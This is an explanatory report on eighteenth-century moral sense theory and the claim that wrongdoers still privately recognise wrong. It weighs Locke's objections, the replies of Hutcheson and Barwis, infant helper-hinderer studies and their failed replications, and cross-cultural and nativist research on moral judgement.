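# Whether an innate moral sense survives wrongdoing, and what that would mean for learning human values

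## What the claim says: moral sense, conscience and three ways of going wrong

Moral sense theory is the view that people have a natural capacity to feel approval or disapproval of motives, actions and characters, regardless of their own interests. Anthony Ashley Cooper, third Earl of Shaftesbury (1671–1713), and Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746) developed the theory in Britain and Ireland in the early eighteenth century. Shaftesbury wrote about it first, and Hutcheson, a Presbyterian minister who became professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, then treated it more systematically. People drawn to the theory often also believe that those who behave badly still perceive right and wrong and know, at least privately, that what they are doing is wrong. In this report, "the persistence claim" means this further belief. If it is true, what people do can be a poor guide to what they value, and their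 consciences may be a better one.

### A bookkeeper who steals

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small building firm enters a monthly invoice from a supplier that does not exist, pays the money into her own account, and adjusts the ledger so that the owner won't notice. She knows that the money belongs to the firm, that the owner would be furious, and that a court might send her to prison. A person with no moral feeling could know all of this too, and would hide the theft just as carefully.

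Shaftesbury allowed for this in *An Inquiry Concerning Virtue or Merit* (rewritten for his collected works of 1711 and put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett in 2011). He granted that even the wickedest creature alive understands that injuring people invites resentment and punishment. So if there is a sense of right and wrong that a thoroughly wicked person might lack, it must be an aversion to injustice for its own sake. The question is whether the bookkeeper has that aversion while she is typing in the invoice.

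Hutcheson defined the moral sense as "a Determination of our Minds to receive amiable or disagreeable Ideas of Actions", prior to any thought of gain or loss to ourselves (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*). "Determination" here means roughly a fact about how the mind is built. He compared the moral sense to the pleasure people take in harmonious music without expecting to profit from it. Shaftesbury put more weight on people's feelings about their own motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lord Shaftesbury* illustrates his idea with someone who wants to harm a rival after losing a fair competition, notices the wish, and dislikes having it. This dislike is a feeling about a feeling, which Shaftesbury thought other animals never have because they cannot reflect on their own passions.

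Conscience is this same capacity, or a learned one, applied to one's own conduct. The word has a broader meaning in ordinary use. *Conscience* (Dent, 1998) includes among its senses the faculty of knowing moral truths, the examination of one's own desires and actions, and plain guilt. Guilt is worth separating from the other two because a person might judge her own act to be wrong and feel very little guilt.

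Recognition means judging or perceiving that an act is wrong, whether or not the person cares. Coady (2023) argues in *The Significance and Complexity of Conscience* that there could be people who know perfectly well that an act is wrong, and grasp the reasons, but do it with indifference or contempt and feel no remorse. Coady would say that these people lack a conscience despite their knowledge.

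Weakness of will is acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. "Weakness of will" and "incontinence" are the usual translations of Aristotle's *akrasia*. The name is a bit misleading, because it applies to the bookkeeper if she judges that she ought not to take the money and takes it anyway, even if she planned the scheme calmly.

### Who built the theory, and against whom

Shaftesbury's two main opponents were Thomas Hobbes and John Locke. He took Hobbes to have reduced morality to self-interest backed by a sovereign's commands. Locke, who had supervised Shaftesbury's childhood education and remained his friend, denied that moral principles are innate and, as Shaftesbury read him, made right and wrong depend on God's will. Shaftesbury wrote that it was Locke who "struck the home blow". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Third Earl of Shaftesbury* reports that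 he considered Locke the more dangerous of the two because Locke's reputation as a sincere Christian made the position respectable.

Hutcheson added a third target, the satirist Bernard Mandeville, whose *Fable of the Bees* he named in the subtitle of his *Inquiry* of 1725. Mandeville suggested that leaders do not really admire public-spirited heroes but find them useful, and put up statues and sing songs of praise to get more of them. In *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (the part of the *Inquiry* that deals with ethics), Hutcheson replied that the trick could not work on the people Mandeville described. If my only idea of good is what is advantageous to me, I can infer from a statue that some crowd found a man useful to them, but I have no reason to admire him. Hutcheson had a similar reply to Hobbes, who explained pity as fear that the same misfortune will happen to us.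 If that were right, the sufferer's character should make no difference, but people pity a good person more.

These replies are fairly strong arguments against the view that approval is only a calculation of advantage. They do much less to show that the capacity is inborn, because a good upbringing might also produce people who approve of things that don't benefit them. Hutcheson thought this impossible. He argued that custom and education give us no new ideas and can only reveal advantages or harms we had missed, but this is a separate and more doubtful argument.

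Later writers agreed that people have some such faculty but disagreed about what it is. David Hume treated moral approval as a feeling. Adam Smith, who had been Hutcheson's student at Glasgow, explained it through the reactions of an imagined impartial observer, whose verdict depends largely on feeling. Thomas Reid held that the faculty produces judgements that can be true or false. Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, accepted "conscience", "moral reason", "moral sense" or "divine reason" as names for it in his dissertation *Of the Nature of Virtue*, and thought it probably included both an act of understanding and a perception of the heart.

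Whether the faculty is a feeling or a power of judgement changes what counts as recognising a wrong. If it is a feeling, a bookkeeper who feels nothing has not perceived the wrong, whatever she might say when questioned. She may still have perceived it if the faculty is a power of judgement.

### Five claims in one

In the form that moral sense writers inspired, the claim that wrongdoers still know right from wrong combines at least five separate claims. Evidence for one often does not support another.

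- The capacity is innate, meaning that it arises from human nature and not from teaching. This can be quite modest. Hutcheson denied that the moral sense involves any innate ideas, knowledge or practical rules, and Shaftesbury, on the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, thought that the inborn capacities need proper socialisation to develop.
- Everyone has it. Innateness does not settle this, since sight is innate and there are people blind from birth. Shaftesbury found it impossible to conceive of a rational creature who could meet the ideas of justice or gratitude for the first time with complete indifference. Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), placed conscience "in every man".
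- It persists through wrongdoing. The bookkeeper recognises that her theft is wrong, both while she commits it and afterwards.
- Its verdicts are correct. What she perceives as wrong is in fact wrong.
- She can access those verdicts. If she asked herself honestly whether the theft was wrong, she would get the answer.

A conscience does not have to be innate to persist. Sigmund Freud, as Coady describes him, thought that children start out amoral and absorb their parents' teaching and attitudes, until an inner agency (the superego) watches and threatens them as their parents once did. Such a conscience is entirely learned, yet it could still trouble an embezzler every month. Showing that conscience comes from upbringing therefore does not refute the persistence claim, though it may well refute the claim that everyone's conscience has the same content. Conversely, a capacity could be inborn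 in every human being and still wear out with use.

Correctness is harder to pin down, because scholars disagree about what Shaftesbury thought the moral sense does. On one interpretation, it detects moral facts that exist independently of anyone's reactions, so it can miss them, much as eyes can misjudge a distance. On the other, morality consists of people's reactions, so the moral sense has nothing outside them to get wrong, although a person can still react to a false picture of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out passages in Shaftesbury that support each reading. On either reading, the founders did not claim that people always judge correctly. Hutcheson wrote that "partial Views" of what an action tends to cause can lead people to do what is really evil while believing it good. Butler held that justice, truthfulness and regard for the common good are, at least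 in general, a universally acknowledged standard. Part of his evidence was that every age and country publicly professes them. This is somewhat better evidence of what people agree to profess than of what they privately perceive.

A person might also have a verdict without being able to put it into words. Shaftesbury describes a worshipper of a cruel god who obeys only out of fear and performs acts he secretly detests. Shaftesbury thought this man still has his sense of right and wrong, however careful he is about saying so aloud or even thinking it as an explicit opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy* points out that Butler, too, made self-deceit and the limits of self-knowledge a central theme. For anyone who hopes to find out what the bookkeeper values by asking her, access to her conscience matters about as much as its persistence, because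 her answers will be of little use if she cannot or will not consult it.

### Shaftesbury's three causes of vice

In Book I, Part 3 of the *Inquiry*, Shaftesbury asked what could stop a rational creature's sense of right and wrong from working, and gave three answers: something takes the sense away, something brings error into it, or contrary desires oppose it while it remains sound. The same bookkeeper, with the same false invoices, could be an example of any of the three.

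The first way of going wrong is to lose the sense of right and wrong. In Shaftesbury's view, a person who has lost it can still tell what is good or bad for other people and for society, because no rational creature could fail to notice that. But she no longer cares, and she neither likes decent conduct nor feels disgust at its opposite, except where her own interests are involved. He thought only contrary habit could cause this loss directly, not mere belief or argument. A bookkeeper in this condition could explain to a trainee exactly why embezzlement hurts a firm, but she would have no objection to it and would worry only about being caught by the auditor.

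Corruption is different because the bookkeeper does approve and disapprove of things, but approves of the wrong ones. Shaftesbury blamed custom and education, with superstitious religion as his main example. He described a man who forces himself to eat the flesh of his enemies, though it disgusts him and goes against his nature, because his nation regards this as an honourable service. The bookkeeper might have learned the trade among people who padded the accounts and admired whoever did it best, and now think it only fair to take a share from a rich owner. Shaftesbury distinguished this from a mistake of fact. If a payroll error had convinced her that the firm owed her the money, he would not have called her vicious, just as he would not blame a man who respects a pirate because he believes the pirate is a philanthropist.

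In the remaining case she sees the theft for what it is, dislikes it, and commits it anyway. Shaftesbury allowed for two kinds of opposing desire: the calm, settled pursuit of some private good, such as paying off a mortgage early, and a sudden violent passion, like lust or anger, which may be strong enough to override even her sense of her own interest. According to Hutcheson, her judgement of the act does not change. A large enough reward may get people to wrong an orphan or betray a benefactor, but it will not make them approve of having done so, just as a doctor's advice can get someone to swallow a nauseating medicine but cannot make him enjoy it.

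Only this last bookkeeper fits the persistence claim as the moral sense writers understood it. The corrupted one sincerely gives the wrong answer, so she has no private knowledge of the wrong to hide. The one who has lost the sense is a little harder to place. She doesn't fit the claim if recognizing a wrong requires some feeling against the act, but she might if it only requires being able to classify the act correctly. The claim would then be true of her in a weak form, though Shaftesbury would not have counted that ability alone as a sense of right and wrong.

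These conditions don't have to be permanent. Hutcheson noticed that people who change political sides for money often despise themselves for it, sometimes for the rest of their lives. He thought that those who do become comfortable get there by gradually twisting themselves into accepting their new party's moral principles, never by reflecting on how much they gained. A bookkeeper could likewise steal against her conscience in January and believe by December that the owner deserved it.

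The owner can see none of this, only the same invoices and the same missing money. Butler's account of conscience makes the difficulty sharper. Butler distinguished the authority of conscience from its strength, using the example of a man who foresees certain ruin and rushes into it for some immediate pleasure. The man follows his strongest desire, as an animal does when it follows bait into a snare, but unlike the animal he acts against his nature. So one motive can be superior to another without being stronger, and Butler thought that conscience is superior in this way to every appetite and passion. If it had power to match its authority, he wrote, "it would absolutely govern the world". People don't cancel that authority by defying it, however often they do so. This is a plausible account of what it is like to act against one's conscience. It also means that bad conduct alone can't count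 against the persistence claim, since a person who always overrides her conscience may behave exactly like a person who has none, and telling them apart requires evidence other than conduct.

Shaftesbury thought that hardly anyone is wholly corrupt, but he never held that every wrongdoer belongs in the last group. His example was a ruffian who endures torture and death rather than betray his associates. He argued that such a man must have some principle of virtue, however badly he applies it. That seems right, but it is much weaker than the persistence claim. The ruffian's loyalty shows that he cares about not betraying his friends, but not that he thinks robbery is wrong. Similarly, a bookkeeper who would never cheat a colleague out of a lunch break might see nothing wrong in the invoices.

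## Is it innate? Locke's challenge, the replies, and the evidence from infants and societies

Locke spent a chapter of *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689) arguing that no moral rule is innate, an attack Shaftesbury thought more dangerous than anything in Hobbes. Much of the chapter is about how people behave while they are doing wrong, so it also bears on the claim that the moral sense persists through wrongdoing. Some of the replies that defend innateness weaken that claim.

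### Locke's argument

The core of the argument goes like this:

1. If God or nature had stamped a moral rule on the mind, everyone would know it with certainty, and would know that punishment follows from breaking it.
2. Nobody who knew a rule in that way could break it "with confidence and serenity".
3. People do break every plausible candidate for such a rule with confidence and serenity, sometimes as whole nations and with public approval.
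4. So none of these rules is innate.

Locke spent most of his effort on the third premise. "View but an army at the sacking of a town", he wrote, arguing that soldiers who no longer fear punishment or censure show no touch of conscience and treat robbery, murder and rape as sport. He took the rest of his evidence from history and travel books. Greeks and Romans left unwanted infants outdoors to die, without pity or remorse. The Mingrelians, a Christian people of the Caucasus, buried children alive without scruple. Gentlemen killed each other in duels wherever fashion made it honourable. Some of his stories deserve little trust, such as one about Peruvians who bred children for food, but historians have good evidence that Greeks and Romans exposed infants. He focused on child-killing because he thought that if any rule were innate, it would be that parents should preserve their children.

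Locke granted the obvious objection that people often break rules they know perfectly well. If someone breaks a rule without disowning it, and fears shame or punishment, Locke took the fear as a sign of some respect for the rule. So the bookkeeper who hides her false invoices is no evidence against an innate rule of honesty. But he thought it impossible for a whole society to publicly reject a rule when every member knew for certain that it was a law, and knew that everyone else knew it too. The exposed infants are therefore much better evidence for him than the sacked town, because the soldiers may well have gone home and condemned robbery like everybody else.

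Locke was less careful with the suggestion that people who reject a rule in practice still assent to it in their thoughts, which is close to the persistence claim. He replied that he had always thought people's actions "the best interpreters of their thoughts", and that a practical principle that produced only silent agreement and no action would be pointless. He contrasted such a principle with the desire for happiness, which he accepted as innate and which never stops affecting what people do. His reply about actions is weak if, as Butler thought, people can defy a conscience that they still have. His point about silent agreement is stronger. A moral sense can influence people without stopping them from doing wrong. The bookkeeper might steal less than she could, for instance, or sleep badly afterwards. But if a moral sense never made any difference to anyone, there would be little reason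 to believe in it.

On Locke's account, remorse doesn't prove that moral rules are innate, because conscience is "nothing else but our own opinion or judgment" of whether our actions are right. He thought people get such opinions from their education, their company and the customs of their country, and then judge their own actions by them. If conscience were proof of innate rules, he argued, contrary rules would have to be innate, because some people conscientiously do what others conscientiously avoid.

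Locke also explained why learned rules might feel inborn. Adults teach them to children too young to remember the lessons. When the children grow up and examine their own minds, they find nothing older than these rules and conclude that God or nature must have supplied them. Introspection therefore can't settle whether a moral conviction is innate or learned, because it would feel the same in both cases. Locke's explanation doesn't show that anyone's convictions are learned.

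Locke still thought moral rules were as true as theorems about triangles, rather than mere customs, and that people could discover them by reasoning. He took the need for reasoning as further evidence that the rules were not innate. Nobody needs a reason to believe that a thing cannot both be and not be, but anyone may fairly ask why promises bind, and a Christian, a follower of Hobbes and an ancient philosopher will give three different answers. He was therefore attacking a specific idea, that moral rules are in the mind from the start, clear and certain before any thinking takes place.

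### The replies of Hutcheson and Barwis

Hutcheson accepted part of Locke's challenge. He did not defend innate ideas, and he agreed that the great diversity of moral opinion counts against them. People with a capacity to approve of kindness still need reason and experience to learn which actions are really kind.

Hutcheson thought that different views of happiness explain much of the diversity. A rebellion looks public-spirited to people who prize liberty and make light of war, but wicked to people who dread civil war more than anything else. The Spartans cared little about possessions and a lot about having agile young fighters, so their law protected skilful theft. He attributed more of the diversity to narrow loyalties, because people who see some group as useless or destructive will leave it out of their concern, or even suppress it in the name of the public good. He thought this was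 how Greeks and Romans with high notions of virtue could approve of enslaving those they called barbarians. He attributed the rest to beliefs about God. Someone who believes that God has commanded a massacre, and that he owes God gratitude and obedience, will see the massacre as his duty.

Hutcheson answered the travellers' tales in a similar way. A people that kills its elderly may believe that it is sparing them an old age worse than death, or saving the young from a burden that would ruin everyone. He pointed out that Europeans accept such reasoning about an overloaded boat in a storm. He also complained of a double standard. Every nation holds some ridiculous beliefs and nobody concludes that its people lack reason, yet when they act on those beliefs, critics conclude that they lack a moral sense.

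Infanticide was harder for him to explain. He supposed that parents who already had enough children might kill a newborn out of self-love, but he could hardly believe that any country regarded this as a good action. That doesn't really answer Locke, who had claimed only that the Greeks and Romans did it openly and that nobody condemned them for it, which could be true even if nobody thought it good.

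Half a century later, Barwis argued in *Dialogues Concerning Innate Principles* (1779) that Locke had refuted a view nobody should have held. In the book, one friend repeatedly raises Locke's objections and another answers them. Barwis agreed that a proposition such as "parents ought to preserve their children" isn't innate, because people construct it from ideas they have acquired. By an innate principle, he meant part of what makes a creature the kind of creature it is, as sight is for most animals. No one is born an optician, but we don't conclude from this that sight is learned. Locke had challenged his opponents to list the innate rules, which Barwis compared to demanding a list of every sensation the other senses could produce.

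Barwis was bolder about remorse, arguing that Locke had only presumed that the soldiers felt none and could have had no evidence of it. He wrote that people in the grip of rage or religious excitement are "but little sensible of the operations of conscience within them", just as they sometimes fail to see, hear or feel what is happening to them, and no one concludes that they have no eyes or ears. He added that people feel the pains of vice much more keenly after the act than during it.

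This is a fair criticism of the evidence about armies, because a witness who saw soldiers laughing in a burning town didn't see them ten years later. But passion only explains short episodes. Parents who leave an infant outdoors because their own parents and neighbours did the same are not acting from passion. To explain settled customs, Barwis had to appeal to superstition, poverty, fear of shame and "some other perverted affection", which could cover any motive.

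Barwis also had a positive argument for an innate moral sense. People everywhere can talk to each other about right and wrong and be understood, and he thought this would be impossible if each person's conscience were only a private opinion, just as a man born blind cannot really follow a conversation about colours. But this doesn't show that the moral sense is innate. People with a common upbringing would understand each other whether or not they were born with one, and people with different upbringings can learn one another's moral vocabulary much as they learn other customs. The argument does suggest that human beings share something, perhaps only the experience of being hurt and resenting it.

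### Whether anything could refute the theory

Together, these replies can explain away nearly any report of cruelty. If the people concerned approve of what they do, it must look kind to them, or God must seem to require it. If they don't approve, passion or self-interest must have overpowered their moral sense. If a traveller mentions neither an excuse nor a passion, the traveller probably didn't stay long enough to find one. Barwis went further and wrote that people who could really do such things without remorse would not belong to our species, which makes the universality of conscience true by definition.

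Hutcheson deserves more credit, since he did say what would prove him wrong. His critics would need to find a country where onlookers with nothing to gain approve of, or are indifferent to, cold-blooded murder and torture that benefit no one. Or they could find people who, when their own interests aren't affected, think no better of the loyal and generous than of the treacherous and cruel. He doubted that such a nation, club or even a single such person existed.

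The claim about single persons is risky, and psychopathy is the obvious possible counterexample. The claim about nations seems safe, but it would be just as safe if conscience were entirely learned. A society that taught its children to admire pointless cruelty to one another would probably not last long, so we would not expect to find one whether or not people are born with a moral sense.

Defending the moral sense in this way also weakens the persistence claim. If Hutcheson was right that people who kill their elderly parents see it as a mercy, then they don't privately know they are doing wrong, just like the bookkeeper who sincerely thinks her theft is fair. Each publicly approved cruelty that he explains as mistaken kindness is another case in which the persistence claim is false. Barwis's appeal to buried remorse preserves the claim, but only where something like rage or fear has buried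 the remorse.

Comparing customs therefore won't settle much. Locke suggested a better test. If education and custom can blot out innate principles, he reasoned, these principles should be clearest "nearest the fountain, in children and illiterate people", and he thought they obviously weren't. Hutcheson thought the opposite was obvious. As soon as children can follow a story, he wrote, they side with the kind characters and detest the cruel and treacherous ones, though nobody has yet taught them about God, laws or the common good. But by that age they have had a couple of years of praise and scolding, so a convincing test would need much younger subjects.

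### Helpers and hinderers on a hill

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published such a test in 2007. Infants watched a wooden shape with large eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. On its third attempt, either a "helper" shape pushed it to the top from below or a "hinderer" shape pushed it to the bottom from above. The infants watched these two events alternately until they began to lose interest. Then an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer to see which one the infant would reach for. All 12 six-month-olds chose the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds, according to *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020). Infants in the same project also preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that the capacity to evaluate others by how they treat third parties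 is universal and unlearned.

This striking result would be a real problem for Locke if it were solid. The first serious doubt was about what the infants were responding to. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill, so infants saw a bounce whenever they saw the helper and never when they saw the hinderer. Both characters also bumped into the climber, which infants might dislike. Perhaps the infants reached for whichever shape they associated with the bounce.

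To find out, Scarf and colleagues varied when the climber bounced. In a group of 16 ten-month-olds who saw the climber bounce at the top, 12 chose the helper. In a second group of 16, the climber bounced at the bottom after the hinderer had pushed it down, and 12 chose the hinderer. In a third group it bounced in both places, and the infants split eight to eight. The researchers removed the bounce for another eight infants, and seven of them preferred a neutral character to the helper. These samples are tiny, but the results fit the idea that the bounce drove the infants' choices much better than the idea that the infants cared about helping.

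Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that the climber's eyes explained the different results. Infants preferred the helper when the climber gazed towards the top of the hill, which made its goal clear. The climber in the Scarf experiments had loose "googly" eyes, so infants may not have understood that it was trying to go up, or that the helper was helping it. This objection is reasonable, but it also means that the preference, if it exists, depends on details that other laboratories can easily get wrong.

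Several laboratories then tried to reproduce the preference and mostly failed. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated another of Hamlin and Wynn's puppet shows, in which a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and one animal helps lift the lid while another slams it shut. In the original study, 12 of 16 nine-month-olds chose the helper. In the first attempt to repeat it, 15 of 24 infants chose the helper, which is not reliably different from chance. In the second, a new team followed a detailed script from Hamlin, and 12 of 24 infants chose the helper.

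Schlingloff and colleagues repeated the hill experiment with 32 infants of about 15 months. They used animated videos made by Hamlin's laboratory, sent her recordings of their pilot sessions, and began the experiment only after she confirmed that their procedure was close enough to the original. Sixteen infants reached for the helper. They calculated that this result was between four and five times as probable if infants have no preference as it would be if every rate of choosing the helper were equally likely beforehand.

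Schlingloff and colleagues describe a 2018 meta-analysis in which Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian pooled 26 published and unpublished studies and estimated that about 64% of infants reach for the kinder character. If that is right, a sample of 32 would still produce 16 or fewer choices of the helper about 7% of the time, so the failure with 32 infants is only moderate evidence against a preference of that size. But it is incompatible with the 93% found in the 2007 experiment. Margoni and Surian also found that Hamlin and her collaborators tend to get larger effects than independent laboratories do, and warned that negative results may have gone unpublished, in which case the true figure would be lower than 64%.

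The best evidence on the hill experiment comes from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. Its members chose this experiment because it was the most widely cited demonstration that infants evaluate others. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports results from 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and kept 567 in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. ManyBabies concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

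With roughly 300 infants in the climbing condition, the study would almost certainly have detected a true rate of 64%. So the 2007 result should no longer count as evidence for an innate moral sense, at least on its own. The null result doesn't necessarily apply to other scenarios, though. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the preference was weakest for helping and hindering (63%) and stronger when infants saw one character give and another take (77%), or one share fairly and another unfairly (69%). It is also unclear whether reaching is a good measure. The ManyBabies analysis left out nearly half of the infants tested, and *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, concludes that current methods have limitations that larger samples cannot fix.

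Looking time may be a better measure than reaching, because an infant reaches only once but can look back and forth many times. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that 11-month-olds did look longer at helpers, in an adaptation of a scenario where a puppet drops a ball and needs it back.

The most surprising evidence comes from babies with almost no visual experience. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-old babies two looping videos side by side. In the first experiment, one video showed a shape approaching another, and the other showed a shape avoiding another. In the next two, one video showed helping and the other showed hindering. The experiments included 90 newborns in total, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*. In all three, the babies looked longer at the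 friendlier event. The difference disappeared in versions where the shapes did not interact socially, which makes it harder to explain by movement alone.

If other laboratories can repeat this, it will be much better evidence for something unlearned than the hill experiment, since five-day-olds have had no moral instruction. One reason for caution is that Hamlin co-led the project, and the gap between her results and those of independent laboratories is a known problem in this field. It would also be odd if newborns distinguished helping from hindering while infants of six to ten months showed no preference, though this may be because the newborns were tested on looking and the older infants on reaching. The notes to *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, an interview with Hamlin, also mention that she has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.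 It seems fairly likely that very young babies notice some difference between friendly and unfriendly interactions, but quite uncertain whether they prefer the helper.

### Liking the helper is not yet seeing a wrong

Even if the preference turns out to be real, it would fall short of a moral sense, since an infant might be drawn to the helper simply because helpers are good to have around. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* introduces the ability as a way of telling "friend" from "foe" and calls it one of the most important skills for survival. That is a good reason for the ability to have evolved, but Hutcheson spent much of his book arguing against this kind of explanation.

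Hutcheson gives an example of the kind of evidence that is missing. Some skilled refugees bring a new manufacturing process to our country and make nearly everyone richer. In a nearby country, brave citizens fight a long war against a tyrant and found a republic that competes with us for trade. The refugees have done us more good, yet we admire the citizens more. Admiring people whose success harms our interests is a fairly good sign that the admiration doesn't come from self-interest. No experiment with a hill and two wooden blocks provides evidence like this, since the infant has no stake in the outcome and loses nothing by choosing the helper.

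Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare reported in 2018 that bonobos, shown comparable scenes, prefer the individual who hinders, possibly because they are attracted to dominant partners. Few people would conclude that bonobos morally approve of hindering, and inferring moral approval from a preference for helpers requires the same caution.

Some experiments get closer to what moral sense writers had in mind. As Schlingloff and colleagues recount, Hamlin and others have reported that infants prefer a character who tried and failed to help over one who tried and failed to hinder, and a character who treats an earlier hinderer badly over one who is nice to it. These results suggest that infants respond to motives, and perhaps even to something like desert, and they are hard to explain by which character is most useful. Scarf and colleagues thought that simple associations between good and bad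 events might explain the preference for characters who treat hinderers badly. More importantly, this work relies largely on the same reaching test and similar sample sizes, so the ManyBabies result is a reason to trust it less too.

Judging oneself also differs from evaluating other people. The infant who reaches for the helper has done nothing wrong, whereas the bookkeeper is supposed to recognise the wrong in her own conduct while she wants the money and has every reason to ignore it. Infant studies of this kind cannot show whether people recognise their own wrongdoing in such circumstances, however well the studies replicate. They could show at most that children start out with some feeling for kindness.

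### What sixty societies approve of

Researchers can now check Locke's argument from customs against better records than travellers' tales. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, 2019) searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already possess. In 961 of the 962 judgements found, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

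This goes against the impression left by Locke's chapter, which lists nations that eat or bury their children, but it does less damage to his actual claim. Locke made an exception for rules "absolutely necessary to hold society together", and he explained why people approve of them: everyone benefits when others keep such rules, so everyone has a reason to recommend them, whatever they think in private. The behaviours that make cooperation possible are more or less the rules he excepted. Hutcheson would also have expected people to approve of these behaviours, since they are mostly ways of being useful to others. The survey is therefore strong evidence that the approval is very widespread, but hardly any evidence about whether people are born with it or learn it because every society needs it.

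The survey also doesn't record whom the rules protect, so sixty societies could all agree that people should help their own group while each approved of killing members of the others. Locke remarked that societies commonly neglect even the indispensable rules in their dealings with one another, and Hutcheson made much the same observation in his account of narrow loyalties.

Other research has found that societies differ in how much intentions matter to moral judgment, which moral sense theory treats as basic. Hutcheson asked his readers to imagine two equally damaged cities, one set on fire by accident and the other by a malicious arsonist, and assumed that nobody could feel the same about both agents. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, put comparable questions to 322 people in ten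 societies. Eight were small-scale communities of foragers, herders and farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a rural town in Ukraine. The participants judged stories about acts such as theft, battery and poisoning a water supply, committed either on purpose or by accident.

People in all ten societies gave intentions and excuses some weight, but how much varied greatly between societies and between kinds of offence. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, intentions made very little difference. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the strong emphasis on intent in Western societies may be a fairly recent product of cultural change rather than a fixed feature of moral judgement.

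A defender of Hutcheson might reply that these people notice intentions but have other reasons for setting them aside. Accidents with a water supply are so dangerous that a community may want to blame carelessness as severely as malice. And in parts of the Pacific, including Yasawa, people consider it improper to speculate aloud about what someone else was thinking, so their public answers may not match their private reactions. Both explanations are plausible, but Hutcheson could always offer explanations of this kind, and each time someone uses one, his theory predicts less about what people will say is wrong.

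### Innate rules, innate biases and ordinary learning

The modern version of the dispute started from linguistics. Noam Chomsky had argued that children learn grammar too fast, and from too little evidence, to be working it out from scratch, so part of it must be innate. John Mikhail, in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), and Marc Hauser, in *Moral Minds* (2006), argued that morality is similar.

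Their best-known evidence comes from trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it permissible to turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. The numbers are the same in both cases, and when researchers ask what the difference is, most people can't state a principle that accounts for their answers. Mikhail thinks they unconsciously apply one. In his analysis, the mind breaks an action down into its causes, means and side effects, and treats harm used as a means as worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Adults who can't state this principle could hardly have taught it to their children, yet quite young children make some of the same distinctions. Mikhail and Hauser infer that the principle, or something that leads to it, is innate.

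If this is correct, people have something closer to innate rules than Hutcheson claimed, although the rules are unconscious and so aren't the clear and certain ones that Locke attacked. The argument is weak where it infers "it is innate" from "nobody taught it explicitly", because children learn a lot that nobody states to them.

Shaun Nichols, Shikhar Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, showed how this might work for a related distinction, between doing harm and allowing it. Suppose a child is deciding between a narrow rule that forbids ten kinds of action and a broad rule that also forbids ten kinds of failure to prevent harm. Nobody tells her which rule is in force. She only sees adults object to particular violations, all of which happen to be actions. Under the broad rule, about half of the violations should have been failures to prevent harm, so each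 example is twice as probable under the narrow rule (one in ten) as under the broad one (one in twenty). After five examples, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. A child who learns this way will come to distinguish doing from allowing without an innate principle or an explicit lesson, provided that she can already represent both rules and that the examples are typical.

Jesse Prinz made a broader case against nativism in *Is Morality Innate?* (2008), arguing that the supposed moral universals are either not universal or too vague to count as rules. All societies restrict violence, for example, but they have disagreed about whether one may kill slaves, enemies, infants or gladiators. He thinks shared problems and emotions that aren't specifically moral are enough to explain the real agreement that exists. He also argues that children have plenty of guidance to learn from,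 since parents punish them, explain things to them and withdraw affection when they misbehave. Scarf and colleagues cited Prinz's criticisms alongside their own results when they questioned the idea that infants are born with a moral compass.

Chandra Sripada took a position in between in *Nativism and Moral Psychology* (2008). He distinguished three views: that specific moral rules are innate, that people inherit a fixed menu of options from which each culture selects, and that people inherit biases that make some rules easier to learn and more likely to spread. He preferred the third. Bans on incest illustrate it. They had already worried Hutcheson, who knew that Christians abhorred incest while some ancient Greeks married their half-sisters and Persian priests their mothers. He attributed the abhorrence mainly to the belief that incest offends God. An inherited bias explains the pattern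 better, because people who grow up together usually feel little sexual interest in each other. This makes a ban easy to accept, so bans turn up in most places, but a society with strong enough reasons can go without one.

The evidence favours something like Sripada's view. It accounts for both the near-unanimous approval of cooperation in Curry's survey and the variation that Barrett found, which would be hard to explain if moral rules were innate. It doesn't depend on the hill experiment. It is also roughly what remains of Hutcheson's moral sense without the assumption that people approve only of benevolence. On this view, people readily acquire moral feelings, some much more easily than others.

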